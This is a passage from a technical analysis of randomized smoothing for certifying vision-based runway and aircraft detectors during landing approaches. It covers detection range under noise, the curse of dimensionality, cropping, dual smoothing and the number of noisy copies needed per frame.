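in one colour channel. With c = 0.1 and σ = 0.25, an aircraft filling a block of 4 by 4 pixels reaches 1.6, and one filling 20 by 20 pixels reaches 8. If the contrast is the same in all three colour channels, the ratio is √3 times higher, which makes 2.8 and 13.9.

How high the ratio must be depends on how many places the detector has to search:

1. A 1024×1024 image has about a million possible positions. To keep false alarms below 5% of the noisy copies, the detector has to ignore any sum less than about 5.4 standard deviations above the background. Noise alone then triggers it at a given position about once in 30 million tries, and somewhere in the image on at most 3.5% of the copies.
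2. An object with a ratio of exactly 5.4 passes this threshold half the time. To pass on 95% of the copies, it needs a further 1.6, or about 7 in total.

The small aircraft, even in colour, would pass on fewer than 1% of the copies. The large one passes almost every time.

Smoothing requires running the base detector on each noisy copy separately, then combining its outputs by median or vote. Averaging the pixels of the copies instead would make a small aircraft visible again. An unsmoothed detector might also find the aircraft easily, because the camera image is clean.

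The formula gives an optimistic estimate of detector performance because it assumes a known shape and size, uniform contrast and a flat, exactly known background. Real scenes have clouds, roads and field edges that can be mistaken for the object even without noise, and a real network won't add up pixels perfectly. But a system that starts with a rough location can use a lower threshold. If GPS and an airport map narrow the search to 100 positions, a ratio of 5 is enough.

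### From pixels to metres

These ratios can be converted into distances using the LARD 2.0 camera specifications from Bougacha and colleagues. At 6,000 m, the same 45 m wide runway covers only about 90 pixels of its 7-by-16-pixel box, because perspective narrows it towards the far end. With a contrast of 0.1 in all three channels, the ratio is 6.6, just short of the target.

A light aircraft seen head-on is mostly thin wing. If its silhouette is about 5 m², a rough estimate for an 11 m wingspan, it covers only 16 pixels at 500 m, although its box is 20 pixels wide. The table shows the greatest distance at which each object reaches a ratio of 7, by calculation, with the certified radius kept at 1.44σ:

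| σ | ε | Runway, contrast 0.1 | Runway, contrast 0.3 | Light aircraft, contrast 0.1 | Light aircraft, contrast 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.14 | over 6,000 m | over 6,000 m | 490 m | 1,470 m |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 5,550 m | over 6,000 m | 200 m | 590 m |
| 0.50 | 0.72 | 2,150 m | over 6,000 m | 100 m | 290 m |
| 1.00 | 1.44 | 760 m | 3,800 m | 50 m | 150 m |

Doubling the radius halves the detection range for the aircraft, because the aircraft's width and height in pixels both shrink in proportion to distance. The runway loses range even faster at a contrast of 0.1. At 70 m/s, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.50 cuts the time between detecting the runway and reaching its threshold from 79 seconds to 31. Searching only 100 positions would extend the range at σ = 0.50 from 2,150 m to about 3,450 m.

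The figures for other aircraft are much worse. Two light aircraft approaching each other at a combined 100 m/s would have six seconds left at 590 m, and that assumes a dark aircraft against a bright sky. A lens with a narrower field of view or a higher-resolution sensor would help, since an object spread over more pixels can be detected through more noise. Halving the field of view roughly doubles the range, but the camera covers less of the sky.

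The same calculation limits the certified radius of any detector, with or without smoothing. Erasing the object takes a change with an ℓ2 norm of c√m in one channel. For the 4-by-4-pixel aircraft in all three channels, that norm is 0.69. A detector that reports the aircraft when it is present and nothing when it is absent cannot have a larger certified radius than this. Erasing an object with a ratio of 7 would take a change of norm 7σ, almost five times the certified 1.44σ. Most of that gap comes from the high threshold needed to search a million noisy positions.

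### Measurements on aerial images

Researchers have measured detection under Gaussian noise in satellite and aerial photographs, but apparently not in images of runways on approach. *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2023) tests eleven detectors on overhead pictures of planes, ships, vehicles and other objects. The detectors were trained on clean images and then tested under 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The standard recipe used in the study sets Gaussian noise at σ = 0.08 to 0.38.

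On clean images, the detectors scored 68–77% at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Under Gaussian noise, their scores averaged 18–25% across the five strengths. Noise was the most damaging group of corruptions. The detectors kept 27–35% of their clean score under noise, compared with 50–58% under blur and 79–86% when the researchers added clouds copied from real satellite images.

The choice of network made a surprisingly large difference. Replacing the ResNet-50 inside one detector with ConvNeXt-T, a newer design of similar size, raised its score under Gaussian noise from 20% to 33%. The clean score fell by only a point, and ConvNeXt-T needs about 30% more computation. Swin-L, a transformer seven times as large, did no better under noise. This suggests that detectors trained without noise score well below what is achievable under noise, and that some of the loss can be recovered with a modest increase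 in computation.

There is less evidence on tiny objects. *Infrared Small-Dim Target Detection with Transformer under Complex Backgrounds* (2021) added noise to infrared images of small, faint targets and found that detection worsened as the noise increased. It calls the four noise settings variances, but they equal exactly 2%, 3%, 5% and 10% of a 255-step scale, so they are probably standard deviations. If so, the strongest noise was σ = 0.10, well below the levels used for certificates.

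*Exploring Resolution and Degradation Clues as Self-supervised Signal* (2022) tested detection on everyday photographs degraded by blur, reduced resolution and noise of up to about σ = 0.1. Enlarging the degraded images before detection improved results for small objects but worsened them for medium and large ones. Enlargement adds no information, so the gain must come from the network making better use of the information already in the image. Enlarging images might help with distant runways, but each pass would require more computation.

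Even when the detector still finds the object, noise shifts the box, and small boxes lose IoU fastest. *Towards Large-Scale Small Object Detection* (2022) defines small objects as COCO does, with an area of up to 1,024 pixels. By this definition, the runway is a small object until the aircraft is about 1.5 km from the runway threshold.

### Erased aircraft and invented runways

A denoiser can't overcome the visibility limit. The denoiser and detector together still work from the same noisy image, so they can't outperform an ideal detector applied directly to it. A denoiser can, however, bring a mediocre detector closer to the ideal.

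With faint objects, the denoiser may do the opposite. A denoiser trained on squared error learns to output the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose one training image in a million has an aircraft at a particular spot. If the aircraft has a ratio of 1.6, a typical noisy copy makes its presence 3.6 times as likely, which is still only about four in a million, so the denoiser will output plain sky. If the ratio is 8, a typical noisy copy multiplies the odds by more than a trillion, and the denoiser keeps the aircraft.

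Carlini and colleagues saw a version of this in photographs. At σ = 1.0, a single pass of the diffusion model produced mostly faithful but blurry images that had lost their fine detail. Running the model in the usual way, step by step with fresh noise each time, produced sharper images but added details that were not in the original, sometimes enough to change what the picture showed. A later sampler without the fresh noise did better than a single pass, raising one CIFAR-10 classifier's score from 36% to 54% at σ = 1.0, but it took 35 runs of the diffusion model per image.

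For landing, detail that the denoiser invents could be worse than detail that is lost. A denoiser trained on approach images might learn that a runway usually lies ahead, and turn a straight road into a runway on nearly every noisy copy. The detector would then find the same false runway each time, and that detection would be certified. If the denoiser instead drew a different false runway on every copy, the detections would disagree and none would be certified.

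A similar problem arises in fine-tuning. Jang and colleagues call a denoised image "hallucinated" if the classifier no longer recognises the original subject, and they exclude such images from training. Otherwise the classifier would be trained to label a picture "dog" when it no longer shows a dog. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.00, this lowered accuracy without an attack from 52.4% to 48.1%, but raised the certified share at a radius of 1.5 from 21.9% to 23.7%.

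For runways, the images left out would mostly be the distant ones, so the detector would train on very few images from the hardest part of the approach. Keeping them in would reward it for reporting runways that the noise hides. A lower noise level may be the only real way to avoid both problems.

### Uneven losses

Smoothing reduces accuracy more for some classes than for others. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2021) found that in ImageNet networks trained without noise, median class accuracy fell from 78% to 10% at σ = 0.25, while the best class still reached 82%. Training with noise helped a lot but did not remove the imbalance. On CIFAR-10 with noise training, accuracy ranged from 67% for cats to 92% for cars at σ = 0.12, and from 22% for cats to 68% for ships at σ = 1.00.

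Their explanation is geometric. The images that the base network calls "cat" form a region surrounded by other answers. When an image is near the region's edge, many of its noisy copies fall outside, so the smoothed region is smaller than the original. With enough noise it vanishes. In one dimension, a region narrower than 1.35σ can't hold a majority of the copies even for an image at its centre. In d dimensions, a ball-shaped region needs a radius of about σ√d, which is the 443 given earlier. Real regions stretch much further than a ball in directions that don't affect the answer, but an answer that depends on many faint details leaves less room for noise than one that depends on a few bold ones.

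A similar imbalance shows up in detectors. *Object Detection based on OcSaFPN in Aerial Images with Noise* (2020) added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, presumably on the scale from 0 to 1, and a slight blur to overhead images. For an ordinary Faster R-CNN detector, AP changed as follows:

| Class | Clean | Noise and slight blur |
|---|---|---|
| Plane | 89% | 77% |
| Ship | 78% | 68% |
| Small vehicle | 62% | 51% |
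| Bridge | 37% | 10% |
| Ground track field | 53% | 12% |
| Roundabout | 64% | 9% |

Size can't explain this pattern, since small vehicles did far better than running tracks. Classes with fewer training examples lost more, according to the paper. Every noisy test also included blur, so the effects of noise and blur are hard to separate. The result for planes is encouraging, but a parked plane seen from above shows its full outline, unlike one approaching head-on. Bridges, which are long and thin like runways, lost almost three quarters of their score.

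A detector with "runway" as its only class can't do worse on runways than on other classes, but it can still fail more often at some distances, on some surfaces or at some kinds of airport. An overall AP could hide this. LARD 2.0 divides the approach into three segments and takes equal numbers of positions from each, so about two thirds of its images come from more than 2,500 m away. At σ = 0.50 and a contrast of 0.1, even the ideal detector, searching the whole frame, would fall short of the 95% detection rate on all of these distant images.

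## How the certified radius depends on image size

Distant objects limit the noise level, which in turn limits the certified radius. A camera with more pixels might ease this limit because it puts more pixels on the same runway. However, papers on smoothing often describe a "curse of dimensionality", in which certificates get weaker as images get larger. The phrase covers several claims, some about the ℓ2 radius and others about the change allowed at each pixel. How much they matter for a landing depends on how the extra pixels are used.

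### One radius, many frame sizes

The formula for the Gaussian radius, σΦ⁻¹(pA), does not include d. At the settings of the earlier examples, ε is 0.36 for both a thumbnail and a frame of 25 million values. For a fixed ε, the per-pixel radius, ε/√d, decreases as d grows. If no value in the image changes by more than ε/√d, the ℓ2 norm of the change is at most ε, so the per-pixel radius is also a certified radius in the ℓ∞ norm.

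The table gives the calculated certified radius in grey levels (steps of 1/255). The last two columns show what is needed to guarantee one full grey level at every pixel, with ε/σ kept at 1.44. The first image size is common for YOLO detectors, and the others are from LARD frames.

| Frame | Per-pixel radius at ε = 0.36 | ε for one grey level | σ for one grey level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 416×416 | 0.13 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
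| 1024×1024 | 0.05 | 7.0 | 4.8 |
| 2448×2048 | 0.02 | 15.2 | 10.6 |
| 3840×2160 | 0.02 | 19.6 | 13.6 |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so σ = 10.6 means noise about ten times as large as the difference between black and white. A detector can still find an object in this much noise if the object covers enough pixels. By the signal-to-noise calculation from the previous section, an ideal detector can find a runway with a contrast of 0.3 at σ = 4.8 once the runway covers about 4,200 pixels. With the LARD 2.0 camera, the runway reaches this size a little under 400 m from the threshold, five or six seconds before the aircraft crosses it.

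For most of the approach, the certified radius is so small that it guarantees little against changes spread over the whole frame. Storing the image rounds each value to one of 256 levels, which moves it by up to half a level. In a 1024×1024 colour frame, these rounding errors have an ℓ2 norm of about 2.0, more than five times the certified radius. They won't cause problems for a detector that works under noise of σ = 0.25, but the certificate doesn't cover these errors.

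If the attacker concentrates on one object, however, the change per value does not depend on frame size. A change of norm 0.36 comes to about 13 grey levels per value when spread over a 4-by-4-pixel aircraft in three colour channels, and to 5 when spread over the 7-by-16-pixel box of a runway at 6,000 m. An attacker limited to whole grey levels can alter about 8,400 values by one level each, whatever the frame size.

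The figure of 13 levels is more useful for an attack that hides an aircraft, while the per-pixel radius is the right one for anything that affects the whole image at once.

### Why other kinds of noise don't help much

Changing the kind of noise does not generally stop the per-pixel radius from shrinking as images grow. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) proves that, for a very wide class of noise drawn independently for each value, the largest ℓp radius one can certify falls as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) when p is above 2. The ℓp norm raises the size of each change to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. It equals the ℓ2 norm at p = 2 and approaches the ℓ∞ norm as p grows, so the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius falls as 1/√d.

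A short argument leads to the same rate:

1. The certificate treats the base network as a black box. It must therefore hold even for a network that just adds up all d noisy values and answers "yes" if the total is below some limit.
2. If the noise on each value has a standard deviation of σ, the noise in the total has one of σ√d. With millions of independent values, the total follows a bell curve almost exactly, whatever the distribution of the single values.
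3. An attacker who adds t to every value raises the total by td, which is t√d/σ standard deviations.
4. The answer flips once this exceeds Φ⁻¹(pA). No certificate can therefore allow a t above σΦ⁻¹(pA)/√d.

Gaussian noise already certifies a radius this large. Changing every input value by t produces a perturbation with an ℓp norm of t·d^(1/p), which gives the exponent in the theorem. At p = 2 the two powers of d cancel, so the limit doesn't depend on image size.

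The argument fails if the noise on different pixels is correlated. For instance, adding the same random brightness to every pixel would hide a uniform brightening with very little noise per pixel. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) shows that correlated noise doesn't avoid the problem. An attacker can also brighten some pixels and darken others by the same amount, and at least d/2 such patterns are at right angles to one another. To hide them all, the noise must be spread out along each of these directions. These contributions add up by Pythagoras's theorem, so the variance of the noise on at least 99% of the pixels must grow in proportion to d. Blum and colleagues conclude that certifying an ℓ2 radius with Gaussian noise and dividing it by √d is almost the best that smoothing can do for the ℓ∞ norm.

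The theorem settles how fast the noise must grow with d, but it doesn't rule out that noise whose values depend on one another could do much better than Gaussian noise at the size of a LARD frame. Suppose the vote share is 92.5% and the goal is to certify changes of up to one grey level everywhere in a 1024×1024 frame. The theorem's constants require a root-mean-square noise of at least 0.11 per value, while the Gaussian method needs 4.8. These constants were not optimized.

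Their experiment used 32×32 CIFAR-10 images and allowed each pixel value to change by up to two grey levels, which corresponds to an ℓ2 norm of 0.435. At their noise level of 0.12, certifying an image against changes of that size requires all but about 1.5 in 10,000 noisy copies to get the same label. They wanted to show that smoothing may struggle to certify 70% of images even at this resolution, although their training method beat the earlier results they compared it with. In a 1024×1024 frame, the same two grey levels correspond to an ℓ2 norm of 13.9, 32 times as large.

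### The limit for the ℓ2 norm

*Completing the Picture* (Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2021) gives a limit for the ℓ2 norm itself. The limit holds for any continuous noise distribution symmetric about zero, including the Gaussian. Other papers usually summarise it as a radius that falls as 1/√d, which seems to contradict a formula with no d in it.

The bound is

r < (5/√d) · B,

where B is the radius of a ball around the clean image that contains a share pA of the noisy copies (with a correction of less than one in a million). But B also depends on d. Gaussian noise has a norm close to σ√d on practically every copy, so B is about σ√d and the bound comes to 5σ. At σ = 0.25, that is 1.25 for every frame size. The Gaussian formula gives 0.77 for a vote share of 99.9%, comfortably below it.

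The bound falls as 1/√d only if B stays fixed while the image grows. The conference poster by Wu and colleagues plots the bound with σ = 1/√d, which keeps B fixed. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same setting for its plot. With this setting, the noise on each value gets fainter as the image grows, from 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 picture to 0.0006, or about a seventh of a grey level, for a 1024×1024 frame. Nobody would choose noise that faint for a large image. The theorem is correct, but for Gaussian smoothing it means only that the ℓ2 radius shrinks if the noise level does.

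### More pixels on the same runway

The important question is therefore how much noise a larger image can tolerate. Cohen and colleagues argue in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that larger images can tolerate more. They show a photograph of a hummingbird at 56×56 and 224×224 pixels, both with noise of σ = 0.5, and the bird is easy to make out only in the larger one.

They also prove a version of this for doubled resolution. The proof works for any whole number k:

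1. Start with a network that works on a small image at noise level σ and has a certified radius of ε. Then photograph the same scene with k times as many pixels in each direction.
2. Before the network, add a step that averages each block of k by k pixels. Averaging k² independent noise values divides their standard deviation by k, so noise of kσ on the large image becomes noise of σ on the small one.
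3. The network now receives the same noisy images as before and gives the same votes. Since the radius formula is proportional to the noise level, the certified radius on the large image is kε.
4. The input dimension has grown by a factor of k², and its square root by k. The per-pixel radius is kε/(k√d), the same as before.

By this argument, the 224×224 hummingbird at σ = 0.5 is as easy to recognise as a 56×56 one at σ = 0.125.

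However, the proof's network for the large image starts by discarding all the detail that the extra pixels supplied. Its certified radius is larger, but it can't recognise anything that the old network couldn't.

Cohen and colleagues' results on two datasets suggest that real tasks fall well short of the ideal, in which the noise a network can tolerate grows in proportion to image width. ImageNet pictures at 224×224 pixels are seven times as wide as those in CIFAR-10, so ImageNet networks would ideally handle σ = 1.00 about as well as CIFAR-10 networks handle σ = 0.14. But raising σ from 0.25 to 1.00 cut accuracy by similar amounts on both datasets, from 67% to 44% on ImageNet and from 77% to 47% on CIFAR-10.

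The larger images helped a little. At a radius of 1.0, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of ImageNet pictures and 22% of CIFAR-10 pictures. But spread evenly over the image, a radius of 1.0 changes each value by 4.6 grey levels on CIFAR-10 and only 0.66 on ImageNet. To allow the same change per value, ImageNet would need a radius of 7.0, and they certified only 12% of its pictures at 3.0. The two datasets aren't fully comparable, because ImageNet has 1,000 categories and CIFAR-10 has ten. Many ImageNet categories differ only in fine detail, so networks trained on it probably use the extra pixels to tell similar things apart rather than to withstand noise.

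### More pixels to see farther

The argument that higher resolution increases the certified radius assumes that the object is at the same distance in both images. If a landing system uses a better camera to find the runway or other aircraft earlier, the object is farther away and the gain disappears.

Suppose a new camera has k times as many pixels in each direction, and an aircraft is k times as far away. The aircraft then covers as many pixels as it did with the old camera at the old distance. Its signal-to-noise ratio at a given σ is also the same, so neither σ nor ε can grow. But the frame has k² times as many values, so the per-pixel radius falls by a factor of k.

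The table shows both choices for a light aircraft with a contrast of 0.3, starting from the 590 m range calculated in the previous section. It does not account for the slightly higher detection threshold that a larger frame requires.

| Frame | Use of the extra pixels | Range | σ | ε | Per-pixel radius (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024×1024 | none | 590 m | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| 2048×2048 | more noise | 590 m | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.05 |
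| 2048×2048 | more range | 1,180 m | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| 4096×4096 | more noise | 590 m | 1.00 | 1.44 | 0.05 |
| 4096×4096 | more range | 2,360 m | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.01 |

The last column overstates the loss from increasing range. In every "more range" row, an attacker who wants to erase the aircraft still has to change its dozen or so pixels, and the certificate still covers changes of about 16 grey levels per value there. Only the guarantee against changes spread over the whole frame gets weaker. For a collision-avoidance camera, doubling the range may well be worth the weaker guarantee.

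### Shrinking the frame

Shrinking large frames before adding noise can increase their per-pixel radii. For example, averaging a 2448×2048 LARD frame in 4×4 blocks leaves 612×512 pixels and reduces the norm of any attack on the original by at least three quarters. A certified radius of 0.36 on the small frame therefore guarantees a radius of 1.44 on the original, which raises the per-pixel radius from 0.02 to 0.09 grey levels.

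Shrinking the image by a factor of four in each dimension reduces a runway 16 pixels high to 4 pixels and cuts its signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of four, just as using σ = 1.00 on the full frame would. Shrinking therefore doesn't improve the trade-off between certified radius and detection range. It does achieve the same trade-off with a sixteenth of the pixels, which matters a great deal when the detector has to run on hundreds or thousands of noisy copies of each image.

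The certified radius on the original frame also depends on how the image is shrunk. Some resizing routines keep every fourth pixel and ignore the rest. An attacker can then put the whole change into the kept pixels, so the radius on the original frame stays at 0.36.

### Cropping around the expected runway

Cropping reduces d without shrinking the runway. The network never receives the pixels outside the crop, so an attacker's changes to them have no effect. Inside the crop, ε stays the same or grows, because a smaller search area allows a lower detection threshold. With 100 positions to search, the ideal detector needs a ratio of 5 instead of 7, which permits σ = 0.35 and ε = 0.50.

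If a first detector chooses the crop from the image, an attack on the image can move the crop, and a certificate computed on one crop doesn't cover another, even if the two overlap almost completely. Smoothing the first detector would limit the movement. If the bounds still allow the corner of the crop to move by 8 pixels in each direction, there are 17 × 17 = 289 possible crops to certify. Snapping the corner to a 64-pixel grid would usually reduce these to one crop, and to four at most. But the first detector must still find the runway in the full noisy frame, so this kind of crop can't extend the range.

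If the crop is computed from GPS and an airport map, an attacker can't move it by changing pixels. The crop must be large enough to allow for navigation errors. With the LARD 2.0 camera, a 1° error in the aircraft's heading or pitch shifts the runway's predicted position in the image by about 15 pixels at any distance. A 10 m error in the aircraft's position shifts it by 1.5 pixels at 6,000 m but by 32 pixels at 280 m.

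If the crop has to allow for 2° and 20 m, a 96×96 crop is more than large enough at 6,000 m. Its per-pixel radius at ε = 0.36 is 0.55 grey levels, about ten times the radius for the full frame. Guaranteeing one grey level everywhere in the crop requires σ = 0.45. At that noise level, the ideal detector could still find a runway with a contrast of 0.3, but not one with a contrast of 0.1. At 280 m, the crop would have to be about 330×280 pixels.

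If someone falsifies the GPS signal, the detector may search a crop that doesn't contain the runway, even though the certificate still holds for that crop. The system fails safely if it reports "no runway found", but not if it mistakes a parallel taxiway for the runway.

A longer lens crops the scene optically. Halving the field of view roughly doubles the number of pixels across the runway while d stays the same, so both ε and the per-pixel radius can double. It also doubles the pixel shift per degree of heading error. In a strong crosswind, the aircraft's nose points to one side of the runway, and the narrower view can leave the runway out of the frame.

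None of this helps with other aircraft, because their positions are not known in advance. Instead, one could divide the frame into fixed tiles and run a separate smoothed detector on each. Each detector's output depends only on the pixels in its tile, so the certificates hold even if every tile changes at once, by a norm of up to 0.36 each. Dividing a 1024×1024 frame into 64 tiles of 128×128 pixels raises the per-pixel radius from 0.05 to 0.41 grey levels. The certificates then cover a change spread evenly over the frame with a total norm of up to 2.9.

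This doesn't contradict the limits for black-box networks, because the certificate uses knowledge of which pixels each of the detector's outputs depends on. The drawback is that objects can straddle two tiles. Overlapping the tiles by half ensures that any object up to 64 pixels wide fits inside one of them, but it takes 225 tiles and 3.5 times as much computation. When the aircraft is near the runway threshold, the runway would still be too large for any tile.

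### Splitting the image in two

Xia and colleagues divide the image in a different way. From every block of 2 by 2 pixels, one sub-image takes the two pixels on one diagonal and a second sub-image takes the other two. Each sub-image therefore shows the whole scene with half the values. Separate classifiers vote on noisy copies of each, and the final answer is the one with the highest total share. With vote shares of pA and qA for that answer, the certified radius is

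R = (σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) + Φ⁻¹(qA)).

To overturn the result, an attacker has to lower the two shares together. The norms of the changes to the two sub-images must add up to at least σ(Φ⁻¹(pA) + Φ⁻¹(qA)). The norm of the whole change is smallest when this sum is split equally, and it then equals the sum divided by √2. If both shares are 0.99 at σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.82, compared with 0.58 for ordinary smoothing.

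But each classifier also receives only half the pixels, and for a small object this cancels the gain. Halving the pixel count divides the signal-to-noise ratio by √2. Restoring it requires dividing σ by √2 as well, which brings the radius for the ideal detector from the previous section back to 0.58.

Real classifiers can do somewhat better, since neighbouring pixels in a photograph repeat much of the same information and networks don't use every pixel perfectly. Xia and colleagues tested the method on 500 ImageNet pictures. The dual figures below use noise levels lower than in ordinary smoothing by a factor of about √2, and each cell shows the better result from two noise levels. "Consistency training" trains the network to give similar outputs on different noisy copies of an image.

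| Preparation of the classifier | Certified at 0.5, ordinary | Certified at 0.5, dual | Certified at 1.0, ordinary | Certified at 1.0, dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 48.4% | 52.0% | 38.0% | 38.4% |
| Consistency training | 54.0% | 58.4% | 42.2% | 44.1% |
| Diffusion denoiser | 46.2% | 53.4% | 31.2% | 38.0% |

The largest gains, in the last row, are also the least secure. The proof requires each classifier to depend only on its own sub-image, but with the diffusion denoiser, Xia and colleagues recombine the two noisy sub-images before denoising them. They argue that an attack designed for the classifier has little influence on the denoiser. However, a certificate should not rely on assumptions about attackers. In the other two rows, the gain is about 4 points (some 20 pictures) at a radius of 0.5 and less at 1.0.

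The method needs two classifiers and twice as many forward passes. Each pass takes as much computation as before, because the method enlarges the sub-images to the original size so that it can reuse existing networks. With two sub-images of equal size, the new bound from Xia and colleagues is √2 times as high as the one they set out to improve, but it still falls as 1/√d under the same fading noise.

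### Second noise distributions, projections and variable noise

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) aims for a certified ℓ2 radius that grows in proportion to √d, which would keep the per-pixel radius constant at any image size. The method also runs the base classifier on copies of the image with a second kind of noise and records the vote share. The certificate then has to hold only for classifiers that match the vote shares under both kinds of noise. This can exclude the half-space classifier, which is the worst case for ordinary smoothing. *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024) improves the constants with one family of noise distributions, but finds that with a second family the radius converges to the formula for ordinary smoothing as d grows.

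The certified radius grows with √d "under mild assumptions", but those assumptions can't hold for a distant aircraft. A change of norm 0.69 erases the previous section's faint 4-by-4-pixel aircraft, so the certified radius can't exceed 0.69 however many pixels the frame has. The method might still help with a runway that fills a good part of the frame, though it requires a second batch of noisy copies.

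Another approach projects the image onto a smaller set of patterns before adding noise. Xia and colleagues mention a 2023 method by Pfrommer and colleagues that does this and guarantees a larger volume of permitted changes. Averaging pixels in blocks is a simple projection. It removes any change that cancels out within each block, such as a fine chequerboard, so the certificate covers such changes at any strength. The projection could instead use the patterns that best describe the training images. This seems risky for landing because those patterns mainly describe sky and ground, so the projection could remove an aircraft a few pixels wide along with the attacks.

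The last option is to adjust the noise to each image, with a high σ when the runway is large and a low one when it is small. But an attack could then change σ as well. In a 1024×1024 frame, the norm of the noise varies so little that a 0.1% increase in σ moves it by 2.5 standard deviations. In the worst case, this increase alone would reduce the share of noisy copies on which a network answers "yes" from 92.5% to 14%. Xia and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Súkeník and colleagues that choosing the noise based on the input also suffers from the curse of dimensionality.

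An aircraft could set σ from its GPS distance to the runway, so that the noise level is the same for the clean and the attacked image. With the ideal detector and a runway contrast of 0.1, σ could be 0.25 from 5,550 m to 2,150 m, 0.50 from 2,150 m to 760 m, and 1.00 within 760 m. The certified radius would rise from 0.36 to 1.44 during the approach, but the aircraft would need a separately trained detector for each noise level.

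## How many noisy copies each frame needs

Even a detector trained for the right noise level has to run on enough noisy copies of every frame to prove a useful radius. The number of copies depends on how small a failure probability the user wants and how large a radius. Lowering the failure probability adds few copies, but enlarging the radius can add a great many.

### The most that n copies can prove

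Suppose a classifier answers "yes" on all n noisy copies of a crop. The true share of "yes" answers, pA, could still be below 1. If it were p, all n copies would agree with probability pⁿ. CERTIFY, the procedure that returns an answer with a radius, can only rule out values of p that make this probability smaller than α. Its lower bound on pA is therefore at most α^(1/n), and the certified radius is at most

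σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)),

even for a classifier that would answer "yes" on every possible copy. For α = 0.001 this gives:

| Copies, n | Highest provable share | Highest radius | Highest radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.003σ | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |

Nine noisy copies are too few to certify a frame, because an evenly split classifier would answer "yes" on all nine about once in 512 tries. The number of copies also limits how large a radius can be certified. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, the share of certified images declines gradually as the radius grows, then drops to zero at this limit.

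Solving the same formula for n gives the smallest number of copies that can certify a radius of ε:

n = ln(1/α) / (−ln Φ(ε/σ)).

| ε/σ | α = 10⁻³ | α = 10⁻⁵ | α = 10⁻⁷ | α = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 | 32 | 44 | 57 |
| 1.0 | 40 | 67 | 94 | 120 |
| 1.44 | 89 | 148 | 207 | 267 |
| 2.0 | 301 | 501 | 701 | 901 |
| 3.0 | 5,100 | 8,500 | 11,900 | 15,300 |
| 4.0 | 218,000 | 364,000 | 509,000 | 654,000 |

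Making the failure probability a million times smaller only triples the number of copies. Raising ε/σ from 3 to 4 multiplies it by 43.

Adding noise therefore takes much less computation than adding copies, as long as the detector can tolerate it. At α = 10⁻⁵, doubling ε from 0.36 to 0.72 with σ fixed at 0.25 raises the minimum number of copies from 148 to about 5,800. Doubling σ as well keeps the minimum at 148, but reduces the distance from which the ideal detector can find a runway with a contrast of 0.1 from 5,550 m to 2,150 m.

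### Bounds on the edge of a box

The same formula limits the bounds on a box coordinate. At the settings of Chiang and colleagues (ε/σ = 1.44 and 99.999% confidence), the upper bound has to reach the true 92.5th percentile. The largest output is too low only if all n outputs fall below that percentile, which has a probability of 0.925ⁿ. This probability drops below 0.00001 at n = 148. With fewer copies, even the largest output doesn't give 99.999% confidence, so the coordinate gets no upper bound.

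A bound from 148 copies is valid but loose. The table again uses the 40-by-20-pixel box, whose edges scatter with a standard deviation of 2 pixels under noise. All the figures are calculated, and the distances are averages.

| Copies | Sorted output used as upper bound | Missed detections allowed | Distance from median | Worst-case IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 148th | 0 | 5.3 pixels | 0.35 |
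| 200 | 199th | 1 | 4.8 pixels | 0.39 |
| 500 | 486th | 14 | 3.8 pixels | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 959th | 41 | 3.5 pixels | 0.54 |
| 2,000 | about 1,900th | about 100 | 3.3 pixels | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | about 9,360th | about 640 | 3.0 pixels | 0.59 |
| No limit | 92.5th percentile | 7.5% | 2.9 pixels | 0.61 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first 500 copies. Going from 500 to 2,000 quadruples the computation and adds 0.06 to the guaranteed IoU.

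The column of missed detections may matter more than the IoU. A copy on which the detector misses the runway counts as an infinite coordinate, so with 148 copies a single miss prevents certification. If the detector finds the runway on 98% of noisy copies, only about 5% of frames would get a certificate with 148 copies, compared with about 92% with 500 and nearly all with 1,000.

Estimating the box takes far fewer copies than certifying it. With 100 copies, the median position of each edge has a standard error of about 0.25 pixels.

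### Eight bounds a frame, hundreds of frames

Each box needs eight bounds, two for each coordinate. An approach from 6,000 m to 280 m at 70 m/s lasts 82 seconds. At an illustrative rate of five frames per second, the approach produces about 410 frames and requires about 3,300 bounds. If each bound fails with probability 0.00001, the chance of at least one false bound during the approach is at most 3.3%.

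Reducing this to one in a million requires a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per bound, which raises the minimum number of copies from 148 to 282. A system that already uses 2,000 copies wouldn't need more, but its upper bound would move from about the 1,900th sorted output to the 1,918th. This widens the bound from 3.3 to 3.5 pixels and lowers the guaranteed IoU from 0.56 to 0.54.

As with the eight bounds of a single box, the calculation doesn't require the frames to be independent. It also overstates the danger, because a false bound is usually only slightly too tight and does harm only if someone attacks that frame with a change close to the worst possible one.

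The main problem is therefore the number of forward passes, not the failure probability. At 2,000 copies per frame, this approach would take about 820,000 forward passes.

### Measured times for classifiers

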